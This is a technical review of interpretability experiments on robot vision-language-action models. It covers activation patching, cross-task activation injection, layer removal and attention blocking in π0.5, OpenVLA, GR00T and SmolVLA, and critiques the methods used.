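Two runs of a flow-matching model can produce different chunks from the same image and instruction if they start from different noise. If a researcher changes both the activation and the noise, the measured effect includes the effects of both changes. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* therefore uses the same noise in each pair of runs and repeats each comparison with eight noise samples. The repetitions matter because a patch may change the choice of path for only some noise samples, as in the cup example.

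The noise causes a larger problem when a patch replaces everything that determines the velocity. Suppose run A starts from noise ε(A) and produces action a(A). The sum of its ten updates is a(A) − ε(A). If a researcher copies the final expert activations from run A into run B at every step, run B makes the same updates from different noise:

final action = ε(B) + a(A) − ε(A) = a(A) + (ε(B) − ε(A))

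Normally, the expert detects the remaining noise and removes it. Here the copied activations fix the velocity in advance, so the difference between the two noise samples stays in the command.

Grant and colleagues measured this in π0.5 by replacing activations in the last two expert layers. With matched noise, the model reproduced the original action exactly. With two fresh noise samples, the errors were 2.18 and 3.73, compared with an action vector length of 1.03. On a physical arm, mismatched noise weakened the effect of the replayed activations and made the gripper commands too large, so Grant and colleagues reused the original noise there.

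The simulated experiments didn't match the noise. One could still identify the task the robot was following from its direction over a whole rollout, because independent errors partly cancel out over many commands. But the experiments are less suitable for judging how precisely a patch reproduces a movement. In one, a half-strength mixture of old and new activations gave a higher similarity to the replayed task (0.705) than full replacement did (0.551). Leftover noise could explain this, since the mixture lets the expert remove some of it. Repeating the comparison with matched noise would test that explanation.

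### Patches that alter later tokens

OpenVLA generates a command one token at a time instead of starting from noise. This takes seven passes, and each pass depends on the ones before. Suppose a patch changes the first action token from bin 128 to bin 150. The model then predicts the sideways movement, height, rotations and gripper position based on a different forward movement. Even if the token doesn't change, the patched activation may affect later positions through attention. A researcher can separate these two routes by keeping the patch but forcing the model to continue with the original token.

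Unlike a flow-matching expert, OpenVLA can't revise a token after choosing it. When two bins have nearly equal scores, a very small change in activations can also make it choose a different bin. Grant and colleagues replaced OpenVLA's activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, which preserved 87% to 96% of the variance, yet the robot failed every task unless the replacement was in the last layer. They attribute the failures to small errors that change a bin and then compound across the seven tokens.

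The same kind of replacement left OpenVLA-OFT with 99.2% success. OpenVLA-OFT computes the whole chunk in one pass and outputs continuous numbers, so patching it doesn't require accounting for denoising steps or earlier action tokens. But it also differs from OpenVLA in its attention pattern and in how many commands it predicts, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the damage came from compounding. Forcing the original tokens back into OpenVLA after each pass would measure that directly.

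### How activations change between steps

Very little research tracks an action expert's activations from one denoising step to the next. Khayatan, Meziane and colleagues (2026) made the most direct measurement in *DiMaS*. They sorted SmolVLA's activations on the Object suite by the speed of the predicted command and kept the slowest and fastest quarters. Then they trained a linear classifier for each layer and denoising step to tell the two groups apart.

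In the first step, when the chunk was still pure noise, the classifiers for the deeper expert layers were already more than 93% accurate. The best layer in the backbone reached 87%. In later steps, accuracy approached 100% at every expert layer, partly because the expert's input was then close to the finished action that supplied the labels. The first step's result is more informative, since the noise can't contain the speed. It suggests that the expert at least partly determines the speed early. However, Khayatan and colleagues intervened at all ten steps together, so they didn't establish which step determines the speed.

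Research on making robots faster provides further evidence. *Dream-Tac* (2026), which describes a robot model that also uses touch, found an average cosine similarity of about 0.997 between neighbouring steps. Such similarity is a motivation for reusing activations instead of recomputing them, which *Block-wise Adaptive Caching for Accelerating Diffusion Policy* (2025) does on a separate schedule for each part of the network. *Evolving Cache Schedules for Fast Diffusion Policy Inference* (2026) found that the similarity between neighbouring steps only weakly predicted how much success a diffusion policy lost when it reused activations, and that the loss varied from one part of the network to another.

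If a network predicted the same velocity in all ten steps, one large step would give the same result as ten small ones. Oi, Otsuka and colleagues (2026), in *ActionCache*, tried one step on VLABench, a simulated benchmark. π0.5's success rate fell from 38.8% to 6.8%, so its velocity must change between steps in ways that affect the task. GR00T N1.6, which normally takes four steps, fell only from 34.0% to 24.6%. These figures suggest that which step is patched matters more in π0.5, but none of these studies patches one step at a time and reports how the effect changes.

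### Changed instructions in π0.5 and GR00T N1.7

In October 2026, Theodor Wulff and Angelo Cangelosi published *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, the most detailed comparison of patching methods on action experts so far. They drew 10,000 moments at random from 378 recorded demonstrations of the ten LIBERO-Long tasks (LIBERO-10 in the paper). At each moment, both models, which had been fine-tuned on these tasks, received two camera images, the robot's state and either the original instruction or a changed one.

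| Change to the instruction | Example |
|---|---|
| Synonym | "mug" becomes "cup" |
| More general term | "mug" becomes "drinking vessel" |
| Reversed direction | "left plate" becomes "right plate" |
| Object that isn't in the scene | "mug" becomes "trombone" |
| Empty instruction | no words remain |

Some of the synonyms, such as "boiler" and "kiln" for "stove", change the instruction's meaning. Directions can be reversed only in instructions that contain one, so those results come from fewer tasks.

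Wulff and Cangelosi patched the expert immediately after the attention operation in each layer, before the feed-forward network. M was the flow-matching loss against the original demonstration. They ran the model with the changed instruction, restored an activation from the run with the original instruction, and measured the difference:

effect = M(changed instruction, original activation restored) − M(changed instruction)

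Attribution patching estimated this effect across the layers, and activation patching then checked a selection of layers chosen partly from those estimates.

| Result | π0.5 | GR00T N1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Layers with large estimated effects | the earliest layers, around layer 6, and after layer 12 | mainly layers 0 to 10 |
| Strongest response to reversed directions | layer 1 | layers 3, 5 and 7 |
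| More sensitive to changes in | verbs | nouns |
| Pearson correlation of estimated and measured effects | 0.089 | 0.946 |
| Spearman correlation of estimated and measured effects | 0.097 | 0.972 |

Reversed directions produced the largest estimated effects in the early layers of both models. Naming an absent object had surprisingly little effect. In GR00T N1.7, replacing a noun with "trombone" had almost the same effect as replacing it with a synonym. The empty instruction had the strongest effect in GR00T N1.7's late layers. Effects were larger overall in GR00T N1.7 than in the other model.

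M is an error, so restoring the original activation should usually lower it and make the effect negative. Yet Wulff and Cangelosi treat negative effects in late layers as unexpected and suggest that later parts of the network compensate for the changed instruction. Under their formula, that explanation would fit positive effects better, because the effect is positive when the changed instruction brings the prediction closer to the demonstration.

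### When the gradient estimate fails

The Pearson correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line, and the Spearman correlation compares only their order. For GR00T N1.7, both are high enough to make attribution patching useful for finding important layers. Neither shows that the estimates are the right size, because estimates exactly half as large as the measured effects would also have a correlation of 1.

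For π0.5, neither the Spearman nor the Pearson correlation differs significantly from zero. Attribution patching underestimated the effects of most layers, especially early ones such as 0, 1 and 5. With reversed directions, it got the sign wrong, estimating effects between 0.0002 and 0.0013 in layers 2, 3, 5 and 14, where activation patching found effects between about −0.05 and −0.35. Leaving out the reversed directions raised the Spearman correlation only to 0.251 and barely changed the Pearson correlation.

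This weakens several of the table's results for π0.5, because the layer pattern and the greater sensitivity to verbs rest mainly on estimates that didn't track the measured effects. The importance of early layers is better supported, because activation patching found even larger effects there. But Wulff and Cangelosi used the estimates to choose which layers to check, so they could have missed layers that the estimates wrongly ranked as unimportant.

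Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that the straight-line estimate gets worse in layers further from the output because more nonlinear operations come in between. This may explain the differences between layers within π0.5, but not the difference between the models. π0.5's expert has 18 layers and GR00T N1.7's has 32, so if distance alone were responsible, the estimate should be worse in GR00T N1.7.

They also suggest that reversed directions push π0.5 past a threshold or into a flat part of the curve. A researcher could test this by moving an activation from its changed value back to its original value in equal steps, for example ten, and measuring M at each one. A straight line would rule out this explanation, while a curve that starts flat and then drops would support it and explain why a gradient at the starting point misses the effect.

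The stop-gradient in knowledge insulation is an unlikely cause, because it doesn't affect gradients within the expert, where these patches were made. Numerical precision might contribute, because the models ran at their default precision, which is partly reduced, and some estimates were tiny. Repeating a few layers at full precision would show whether it does.

For whole layers, researchers can often measure the effect of patching directly instead of estimating it. π0.5's action expert has 18 layers, and the backbone's activations can be saved and reused, so measuring every layer with the flow-matching loss takes 18 short runs per example. Attribution patching saves much more computation when a study covers thousands of neurons or token positions. In that case, directly patching a random sample of components as well as the highest-ranked ones would show whether the estimate misses important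 components.

The paper gives one random seed, 42, but doesn't specify a denoising step or break down the results by noise level. An estimate that works near the end of denoising might fail at the beginning, when a small change can still redirect the whole movement, and averaging over noise levels would hide that failure.

### Large effects with little change in similarity

Wulff and Cangelosi also measured how much each changed instruction altered the activations, using centred kernel alignment (CKA). CKA asks whether two sets of activations arrange the same inputs in a similar way. If examples 1 and 2 are close together and example 3 is far away in both sets, CKA is high. Let X and Y hold the activations from the two sets, with one row per example and the average row subtracted. In its common linear form:

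CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

Here ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. CKA ranges from 0 to 1, where 1 means the arrangements are the same apart from rotation and overall scale.

In π0.5, CKA stayed high and fell visibly only for empty instructions and reversed directions. GR00T N1.7's activations changed more, with a dip in CKA every four layers. The more severe changes generally lowered CKA further, but reversed directions left it almost unchanged despite having some of the largest estimated effects on the loss.

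Wulff and Cangelosi propose that words such as "left" and "right" have similar vectors because they appear in similar contexts, so swapping them moves the activations only slightly while changing the action a lot. We can't conclude from CKA that the activations moved only slightly, because CKA subtracts the average activation. If reversing the direction added the same vector d to every example's activation, this subtraction would remove d, and CKA would remain exactly 1 however large d was. Real changes won't be this uniform, particularly if some instructions change from left to right and others from right to left. Measuring the average distance between each example's activations before and after the swap, without centring them, would distinguish a small movement from a large shared one.

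### How much the architecture explains

In GR00T N1.7, the estimated effects seem to follow the model's layer design. The action tokens can attend to the instruction at layers 0, 4, 8 and so on, and the effects rise and fall through the early layers. But they peak at odd-numbered layers, where the action tokens exchange information with each other after a cross-attention layer. A peak can therefore mark where the network spreads or uses information about the instruction, rather than where that information enters.

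π0.5's expert can attend to the backbone at every layer, and it shows no such regular pattern. Wulff and Cangelosi present the link to architecture as a hypothesis, since the two models also differ in their backbones, training data and number of layers. A stronger test would train two copies of GR00T N1.7 that differ only in which layers can read the instruction. If the peaks moved with those layers, the design would be the likely cause. To compare the two kinds of expert, researchers could attach both to the same backbone, as the developers of *Beyond Data Scaling* did when they compared action heads.

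The effects also don't show that either model understood the instruction, because the loss was still measured against the original demonstration after the instruction changed. If the new instruction names the right plate and the model correctly moves towards it, the loss rises because the person in the recording went to the left one. A large effect could therefore mean that the model followed the new instruction or that the change disrupted its predictions. Comparing the predicted path with a new demonstration for the right plate would tell the two apart.

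In Jiang and colleagues' rollouts on the Object suite, GR00T N1.7 switched to a newly named object even less often than π0.5 did, which is a reason for caution about its larger effects. Those rollouts used different tasks, however, and losses from the two models may not be on the same scale.

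## Choosing where to intervene when a model has several internal streams

In OpenVLA, "the residual stream at layer 10" means one vector at each token position. In π0.5, the same phrase could mean a vector in the backbone or a vector in the action expert, because both have 18 layers. Patching one can have a very different effect from patching the other, so readers can't interpret or repeat a π0.5 result reported with only a layer number.

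### Backbone, expert and the connection between them

A third place to intervene is the keys and values through which π0.5's expert reads the backbone. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* therefore uses separate symbols for the backbone's residual stream at a layer and for what a given expert layer receives from the backbone.

| What a researcher replaces in π0.5 | What the patch can change |
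|---|---|
| Backbone's residual stream after layer 10 | later backbone layers, and everything the expert reads from them |
| Keys and values that the expert reads at layer 10 | the expert from layer 10 on, but not the backbone |
| Expert's residual stream after layer 10 | later expert layers, in the denoising steps that the patch covers |

The connection also differs between models. MolmoBot gives its expert the backbone's activations at each layer, while MolmoAct2 gives its expert keys and values.

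*From Pixels to Actions* (2026) patches this connection in a model with a 40-layer backbone and a 28-layer expert, so the layer numbers don't match. The expert reads 28 layers spread across the backbone in one version and layers 12 to 39 in another. In the second version, expert layer 10 would read backbone layer 22 if the layers are paired in order. The researchers patched the first version by replacing the keys and values at one expert layer with those from another observation and task. The wrist camera's image mattered most around expert layers 6 to 10. The instruction mattered most at expert layer 0, with a smaller rise near layer 17. Patching the backbone's residual stream couldn't have separated these effects as cleanly, because a change at an early backbone layer also alters what later expert layers receive.

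### Layers that alternate

SmolVLA and GR00T alternate cross-attention and self-attention layers, which complicates the choice further. Suppose a researcher overwrites the action tokens' vectors after layer 10 with vectors from another task. If layer 11 uses cross-attention, it immediately adds information about the current scene. If layer 11 uses self-attention, it first mixes the replaced vectors with each other, and information about the current scene enters only at layer 12. A difference between patching layer 10 and patching layer 11 may therefore reflect the distance to the next cross-attention layer. Comparing layers of the same type is safer.

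*APT* (2026) describes an expert whose neighbouring layers also have different training histories. Its developers first train half of the layers with the instruction masked, so these layers learn to predict actions from images alone. They then insert a new layer after each trained one to bring in the instruction. If a patching study found that sensitivity to language rises and falls from layer to layer in this expert, the pattern would probably be a result of this training procedure.

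### Where the hook goes

Researchers usually intervene with a hook, a function that runs when the program calls a chosen part of the network and can replace that part's output. Leaving out rescaling, a layer computes

u = h + attention(h)

h′ = u + m, where m = feed-forward(u)

In most models, researchers can hook the wrapper, the code that runs the whole layer, and replace the layer's output, h′. SmolVLA's code skips the wrapper and calls the parts of each layer directly, so a hook on the wrapper never runs. Grant and colleagues therefore hooked SmolVLA's feed-forward networks, which let them replace m but not u, so everything that earlier layers wrote to the stream still passes through. In the other VLAs, they replaced all of h′.

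Where you intervene can determine whether the intervention works. In attempts to restore a missing goal by editing SmolVLA's backbone, replacing the residual stream worked in 44 of 50 rollouts, while replacing only the feed-forward outputs worked in none.

Grant and colleagues checked their hooks by making an edit that should change nothing and confirming that the output stayed the same. This catches a hook that corrupts the model, but not one that never runs, which also leaves the output unchanged. Adding a large random vector and confirming that the output changes would catch the second kind. In their tests on ACT, a small policy without language, injected activations left every action identical, as they would if the hook never ran, so Grant and colleagues don't count ACT as evidence about injection.

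### Replaying one task during another

Cross-task injection extends activation patching to a whole rollout. Grant and colleagues record a policy's activations while it completes task A. They then start task B, with B's scene and instruction, and overwrite the activations at every time step t:

h_B(ℓ, t) ← h_A(ℓ, t) for each chosen layer ℓ

In π0.5, the intervention overwrote all 50 action positions in layers 16 and 17, the last two of the expert, with recorded activations. If the recording ended before the new rollout did, the policy continued without injection. Activations representing a concept such as "pick up the cup" were expected to lead the robot to the right object in scene B, while activations representing a fixed path were expected to make it repeat the movement from task A.

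To tell which happened, they compared each patched action with the actions from normal runs of A and B:

Δ(t) = cos(a_patched(t), a_A(t)) − cos(a_patched(t), a_B(t))

override rate = share of cases with Δ > 0.05 among those with |Δ| > 0.05

A positive Δ means the movement points more in A's direction than in B's. The formula excludes near-ties, where the two similarities differ by 0.05 or less. It uses time steps, but the paper's confidence intervals treat each episode as one observation.

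| Model | Episodes | Success on task B | Override rate | Rate with near-ties included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1,968 | 2.6% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 5.0% | 96.4% | 77.9% |
| X-VLA | 3,150 | 0.0% | 99.8% | 39.5% by action direction, 52.8% by gripper velocity |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 0.0% | 52.1% | 52.1% (its measure has no near-ties) |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 0.0% | 57.0% | 6.7% by gripper velocity |

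Grant and colleagues' project page still shows some older figures. It gives 77.9% for OpenVLA-OFT, which matches the latest paper's rate when near-ties are included. For SmolVLA, it gives 15.8% for injection into the expert and 9.0% for injection into the backbone, while the latest paper gives 78.6% and 25.6%.

Near-ties make up 60% of X-VLA's steps, so its 99.8% rate covers only the other 40%. If the near-ties had split evenly between the two tasks, including them would give a rate of about 70%. The actual rate is 39.5%, so almost none of them leaned towards A. OpenVLA-OFT shows the same pattern: near-ties are 20.9% of its cases but add less than two percentage points to its rate. The paper describes OpenVLA-OFT's measure as action direction in one place and gripper velocity in another.

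At least 87% of GR00T N1.5's rollouts with saved paths moved more like task B than task A, but none of the 270 completed B. By this measure, the injection disrupted the policy more than it redirected it, so the model's low rate by gripper velocity doesn't mean that it carried on with B. The results also vary with the tasks. GR00T's rate by action direction was 85.6% on the Goal suite, 52.2% on Object and 33.3% on Long. X-VLA's rate was 54.2% with a different simulated arm, the WidowX.

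### What a replay near the output can show

Grant and colleagues conclude that π0.5 uses "coordinate-bound motor programs", meaning stored movements tied to places in the workspace. But overwriting layer 17, the last layer of the action expert, fixes the predicted velocity in advance, so the current scene can't affect it.

An override rate near 100% is thus almost guaranteed, whether or not the policy memorised where the object stood. If π0.5 had used the camera to locate a bowl during the recording, it would already have turned the bowl's position into commands by layer 17, and replaying those activations would send the arm to the same place. Injecting the activations at an earlier expert layer would be a better test, because the later layers could still use the new scene to correct the movement.

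For each pair of tasks in the OpenVLA-OFT experiment, Grant and colleagues injected activations at layer 0, 8, 16, 24 or 31, or at all layers. The 96.4% figure pools these six conditions, so it doesn't show whether early injections were as effective as late ones. On the Object suite, 19.7% of the injected rollouts still completed task B.

They also tried partial replacement in π0.5's last two expert layers:

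h ← (1 − α) · h_B + α · h_A

| α | Rollouts that followed A | Rollouts that completed B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 of 35 | 34 of 35 |
| 0.25 | 4 of 35 | 19 of 35 |
| 0.50 | 34 of 35 | 3 of 35 |
| 0.75 | 35 of 35 | 5 of 35 |
| 1 | 35 of 35 | 4 of 35 |

At α = 0.25, injection stopped many rollouts from completing B but redirected only a few to A. At α = 0.5, nearly all followed A. Grant and colleagues take this to mean that injection biases behavior gradually rather than working only at full strength. The 35 rollouts at each strength come from just seven pairs of tasks.

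The override measure is lenient about timing. With task A's recorded steps in shuffled order, 87.0% of 54 rollouts still counted as overrides, compared with 100% in the original order. For three other versions of π0.5, between 70.4% and 83.3% of shuffled rollouts counted. A robot that performs a movement's steps in random order isn't reproducing its path, so a high override rate doesn't show that the robot followed A from start to finish. Comparing the shapes of whole paths is stricter, and 90.7% of π0.5's unshuffled rollouts on the Goal suite were still closer to A by that measure.

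### Random directions and unfamiliar activations

A large enough disturbance might make a policy fall back on whatever familiar movement is closest. To test this, Grant and colleagues repeated their random-vector control on π0.5 with 200 rollouts. The random vectors cut success on task B from 95% to 30% on the Goal suite and from 92% to 0% on Object, but they didn't steer the policy towards A. Its movement pointed more towards A than B 45.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

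They also measured how unusual the injected activations were, using the Mahalanobis distance:

d(h) = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

μ is the average of normal activations and Σ is their covariance, which describes how much they vary in each direction. A deviation counts for more in a direction where activations normally vary little. After estimating μ and Σ from six Goal tasks, Grant and colleagues compared injected activations from the other four tasks with normal ones. At layer 16, the average distances were 46.9 and 18.0. Only 0.4% of the injected activations fell within the range that covers 95% of normal ones. When the estimate also included the source tasks, the gap narrowed to 32.9 against 20.0.

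The injected activations are therefore unfamiliar, but the random vectors are at least as far from normal and don't reproduce A's movement. This is good evidence that the content of the activations matters. It doesn't distinguish a memorised location from commands that the policy worked out by looking, since replaying either would reproduce A's movement better than a random vector would.

### The UR10e test with displaced objects

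Grant and colleagues repeated the experiment on a UR10e, an industrial arm, after fine-tuning π0.5 on 335 demonstrations of seven tabletop tasks. Without injection, the fine-tuned model succeeded in 160 of 210 attempts. They then injected activations from stacking blocks while telling the arm to put a soft toy in a bowl, and the reverse. The table gives the number of rollouts in which the arm performed the injected task instead of the instructed one.

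| Replacement in the last two expert layers | Block activations, toy instruction | Toy activations, block instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded activations | 26 of 26 | 18 of 26 |
| None | 0 of 24 | 0 of 25 |
| Random vectors of the same length | 0 of 25 | 1 of 23 |

In the eight rollouts that didn't end in the toy task, the arm reached for the toy first and did something else only after failing to grasp it.

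In a second test, the researchers moved the object the arm had picked up in the recording 10 to 15 centimetres away. In all 50 rollouts, the arm went to the old position and closed its gripper on empty air, or on another block if one stood there. When they swapped two blocks, it stacked them in the wrong order. These results confirm that the replay works on a physical robot, but an arm executing recorded commands cannot follow a moved object.

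Without injection, the same policy reached for the object in its new position, so on this arm π0.5 could use its cameras to find an object that had moved. But when the recorded activations ran out and the policy regained control, the arm performed fragments of its training tasks at the places where it had learned them. By then it was in a situation unlike its demonstrations, so this may show how the policy behaves in unfamiliar conditions rather than how it normally works.

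### Coordinate frames and narrow training

Even if π0.5 stores locations, the experiments don't establish what they are relative to. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that the policy might use positions relative to the scene that happen to match fixed workspace coordinates. Shifting or rotating the entire simulated world would distinguish the two, but they didn't try it.

Another test is to change the arm's starting position. In simulation, π0.5's commands are displacements, such as "2 centimetres forward", so if the arm starts 5 centimetres further left and repeats them, it also ends 5 centimetres further left. A policy that stored absolute positions would compensate and reach the original endpoint. Full injection at layer 17 can only produce the shifted endpoint, so this test also needs injection at an earlier layer or an unmodified policy.

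Rollouts without injection also suggest sensitivity to layout. On one task in the Long suite, π0.5 failed all 25 rollouts in one range of starting layouts but succeeded in 23 and 20 of 25 in the neighbouring ranges. X-VLA and SmolVLA also failed all 25 in that range, while OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 23. The failures are consistent with a policy that has learned particular positions, although an awkward viewpoint or a difficult grasp could also explain them.

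Narrow fine-tuning might make policies memorise. Grant and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on 168, 512 and 1,693 demonstrations from the Goal suite. All three versions succeeded in at least 97% of normal rollouts, and injection redirected each version in all 54 injected rollouts. But all the demonstrations came from the same ten tasks, so the experiment varied the amount of data but not its diversity. Grant and colleagues predict that more diverse data will make policies harder to override. Injection into the last layers is a poor test of that prediction, because it should work on almost any flow-matching expert.

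### Does the backbone choose the goal?

Grant and colleagues propose that the backbone selects the goal and the expert holds the coordinates. Their main evidence is from SmolVLA, where the override rate was 78.6% for injection into the expert and 25.6% for injection into the backbone. Expert injection usually sent the arm to the wrong place, while backbone injection usually left it stalled until time ran out.

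SmolVLA's overall rate of 52.1% is the average of these two figures, whereas π0.5's 99.6% comes from the expert alone, so it is fairer to compare π0.5's rate with the 78.6% for SmolVLA's expert. Grant and colleagues attribute SmolVLA's lower rate to its alternating layers, which repeatedly bring in the current scene. Another possible explanation is that the hooks replaced only feed-forward outputs in SmolVLA but the whole residual stream in π0.5. This may also have understated the backbone's influence, since replacing feed-forward outputs alone failed to restore a goal there. Repeating the experiment on SmolVLA's full residual stream would show how much of each difference remains.

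Probes provide weaker support. In SmolVLA, a probe on the expert recovered 58% as much information about the state of the scene as an ideal reference, while a probe on the backbone recovered 13%. In π0.5, a classifier identified the goal more accurately from the backbone (76.4%) than from the expert (62.6%), but that comparison uses the backbone's best layer and the expert's last. The gap shrinks to 10 percentage points if both use their best layer, and to 6.3 if both use their last. The SmolVLA result also supports only the part of the claim about coordinates, and the π0.5 result supports only the part about goals.

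The backbone half has better causal evidence, because edits at the instruction positions restored a missing goal in four of the five VLAs. The evidence that goals and movements are separate inside π0.5's expert is less convincing. Grant and colleagues found the 20 of 1,024 activation dimensions at layer 17 that best distinguished the tasks, then copied only those from task A into task B. Task B still succeeded every time in three of five pairs, which they take as evidence that the expert stores the goal separately from the movement. But copying 15 dimensions linked to movement had similarly little effect, though it should have changed the robot's path if those dimensions controlled it. Replacing so few dimensions may have little effect whichever ones are chosen, and copying a random set of 20 would test this.

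### Zeroing, bypassing and removing layers

Researchers also look for important layers by disabling them one at a time. "Disabling" can mean any of several operations, and they give very different results.

| Operation | Stream after the layer | Example | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the layer's whole output to zero | 0 | any one layer of X-VLA, or of GR00T N1.5's action transformer | 0% |
| Set the feed-forward output to zero | h + attention(h) | one layer of SmolVLA's expert, Goal suite | 71.0% on average, from 74.8% |
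| Bypass whole layers | h | 4 of OpenVLA-OFT's 32 backbone layers, Goal suite | 78%, from 98% |
| Remove layers, then fine-tune | h, and the other layers adapt | 16 of GR00T N1.5's 32 layers, four-suite average | 93.0%, from 93.9% |

Setting a layer's whole output to zero also erases what all the earlier layers wrote to the stream, so a layer that added nothing would still look essential. Grant and colleagues therefore call their scores for X-VLA and GR00T upper bounds on a layer's importance. SmolVLA's scores can't be compared with these, because zeroing its feed-forward output leaves the rest of the stream intact. Even with this narrower intervention, SmolVLA's average on the Long suite fell from 41.2% to 19.2%.

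In *Drop-Then-Recovery*, Sun, Feng and colleagues (2026) bypassed eight of OpenVLA-OFT's 32 backbone layers, which reduced success to 18% in a test of 50 rollouts. Bypassing only the attention operations in eight layers left success at 98%, but bypassing the feed-forward networks in just four layers reduced it to zero. They had chosen the layers that changed their inputs least, so a small change to the stream did not mean a layer was unimportant.

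Removing layers has very different effects when the model is fine-tuned afterward. Sun and colleagues took one part of π0.5 at a time, removed either every second layer or all but the first and last, and fine-tuned the resulting model on LIBERO. The unmodified model succeeded in 91.7% of rollouts.

| Part of π0.5 | Half of the layers removed | Only two layers kept |
|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder | about 81% | 62.4% |
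| Language layers of the backbone | 93.3% | 91.0% |
| Action expert | 93.2% | 26.2% |

They conclude that the language layers are highly redundant and that vision and action are much less so. The action expert shows less redundancy than the language layers only when two layers remain.

The joint attention in π0.5 makes even "removing a layer" ambiguous. The expert needs keys and values from every backbone layer, so Sun and colleagues kept the matrices that produce them, about a quarter of each removed layer's parameters, and continued to train them during fine-tuning. A "removed" layer therefore no longer changed the backbone's own stream, but it could still learn to supply useful information to the expert. OpenVLA-OFT has no such connection, so they could remove its layers completely.

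The GR00T N1.5 result in the table of operations comes from *Finetuning Vision-Language-Action Models Requires Fewer Layers Than You Think* (2026), which describes removing seven backbone layers, one of the four added self-attention layers and eight of the 16 action-transformer layers before fine-tuning. The model could relearn its tasks without those eight action-transformer layers, even though Grant and colleagues found that zeroing any one of the 16 caused complete failure. The eight that remained still alternated between cross-attention and self-attention, so the result doesn't show that the model could do without either kind.

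The same researchers chose which layers to remove by measuring CKA between each layer and the one before, treating high similarity as a sign of redundancy. *AutoPruner* (2026) reports a counterexample. In the StarVLA model, layer 6 had a CKA of 0.9986 with its neighbour, which made it the first candidate for deletion. But bypassing it changed the actions substantially, and deleting it brought success below 90%. A layer can make a small change to a large vector and still supply information that later layers depend on.

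Sun and colleagues instead estimated how much each layer matters to the action. They imagined a multiplier α on everything the layer adds, F(h), and computed the slope of the action loss L at α = 1:

importance = average of |∂L/∂α| = average of |(gradient of L at the layer's output) · F(h)|

This is attribution patching with the layer's contribution set to zero. In a test that kept only two of π0.5's 18 language layers, choosing them by this score kept layers 0 and 5, and the fine-tuned model reached 92.2%. Choosing by similarity kept layers 16 and 17 and gave 81.9%.

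That result is compatible with *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains*, where π0.5 worked well when its expert read only backbone layers 14 to 16. In that experiment, the earlier layers still ran and passed their results forward, whereas Sun and colleagues removed most of the computation itself. A layer can be a good place to read information that earlier layers computed.

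Success after fine-tuning shows whether a model can learn the tasks without a layer, not whether the original model used it. The result also depends on the benchmark. On LIBERO-Plus, removing half of π0.5's language layers lowered average success from 81.4% to 77.6%. The largest drop, from 60.3% to 49.7%, came when the arm started in a different pose. With changed instructions, success fell less, from 70.9% to 65.8%, so the language layers also helped the robot handle physical changes that standard LIBERO barely tests.

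## Attention maps, attention blocking and changed inputs

Removing a layer doesn't show which of its inputs it was using. Attention weights give the share of an action token's attention that each image patch or word receives, but what those shares mean depends on which positions the token can attend to and what information earlier layers have already added there.

### What an attention map covers in each type

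| Type and system | Positions an action token can attend to | What those positions may already contain |
|---|---|---|
| Token-by-token: OpenVLA | image, instruction and earlier action tokens | instruction positions can contain image information, but not the reverse |
| Parallel regression: OpenVLA-OFT | every position | information from any other position |
| Layer-coupled expert: π0.5 | backbone positions and other action tokens | image and instruction positions have exchanged information |
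| Separate action transformer: GR00T N1.7 | finished backbone vectors, in cross-attention layers only | whatever the whole backbone moved there |
| Encoder-fed: X-VLA | image, text and action tokens | the encoder has already mixed image and text |
| Unified denoising: DFM-VLA | image, text and action tokens | action positions contain guesses from earlier passes |

The first row follows from the order of OpenVLA's input. Image patches come before the instruction, and each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the patches cannot attend to the instruction. In π0.5, image patches and instruction tokens can attend to each other.

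X-VLA's encoder mixes instruction and image information, which can make an attention map misleading. Suppose the instruction asks for the red mug, and the encoder uses those words to mark the mug's image token as the target. An action token might then give 90% of its attention to that image token and 2% to the words. A reader of the map would conclude that the instruction hardly mattered, although it determined which image token received the attention.

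Repeated passes and alternating layers also make attention maps harder to interpret. π0.5 has 18 expert layers and runs ten denoising steps, which gives 180 maps per attention head for each action token. In GR00T N1.7, most layers put zero weight on the instruction by design, so averaging over all layers understates how much the remaining layers attend to it.

Jiang and colleagues used a measure that also accounts for the size of what each position contributes:

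e(i, j) = sum over layers and heads of w(i, j) · c(j)

share(i, j) = ‖e(i, j)‖ / sum over all positions k of ‖e(i, k)‖

Here c(j) is the content vector after the head's output matrix is applied. On LIBERO, the instruction's share was 25.6% to 27.9% in π0.5 and 18.5% to 23.4% in GR00T N1.7. On RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots, π0.5's share was about 1.7%. The measure still assigns each contribution to the position it came from, so instruction information that reaches the action through an image token counts as vision.

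### Blocking attention in π0.5 and OpenVLA

Blocking attention tests whether a model needs a route between two groups of tokens. Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Trace*, added a term M to the attention scores:

w(i, j) = softmax over j of ( q(i) · k(j) / √d + M(i, j) )

M is minus infinity for blocked pairs, which makes their weights zero, and 0 for all others. The remaining weights still have to sum to 1, so blocking some pairs also amplifies the rest. If the instruction had 25% of the weight, blocking it increases every other weight by a third.

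The table gives success rates over 200 rollouts per suite, with attention blocked in every layer. "Text" includes formatting tokens such as the newline after the instruction and, for OpenVLA, a fixed question around the instruction.

| Model and blocked route | Long | Goal | Spatial | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, nothing blocked | 93.5% | 96.0% | 98.5% | 99.5% |
| π0.5, action to image | 0% | 4.0% | 0% | 0% |
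| π0.5, action to instruction words | 86.0% | 97.0% | 100% | 99.5% |
| π0.5, action to all text | 39.0% | 96.5% | 99.0% | 98.0% |
| π0.5, between image and text | 0% | 11.5% | 77.0% | 71.5% |
| π0.5, between image and text, and action to all text | 71.5% | 10.5% | 70.5% | 46.0% |
| OpenVLA, nothing blocked | 58.0% | 74.5% | 75.5% | 74.0% |
| OpenVLA, action to image | 1.0% | 16.0% | 44.0% | 32.5% |
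| OpenVLA, action to all text | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

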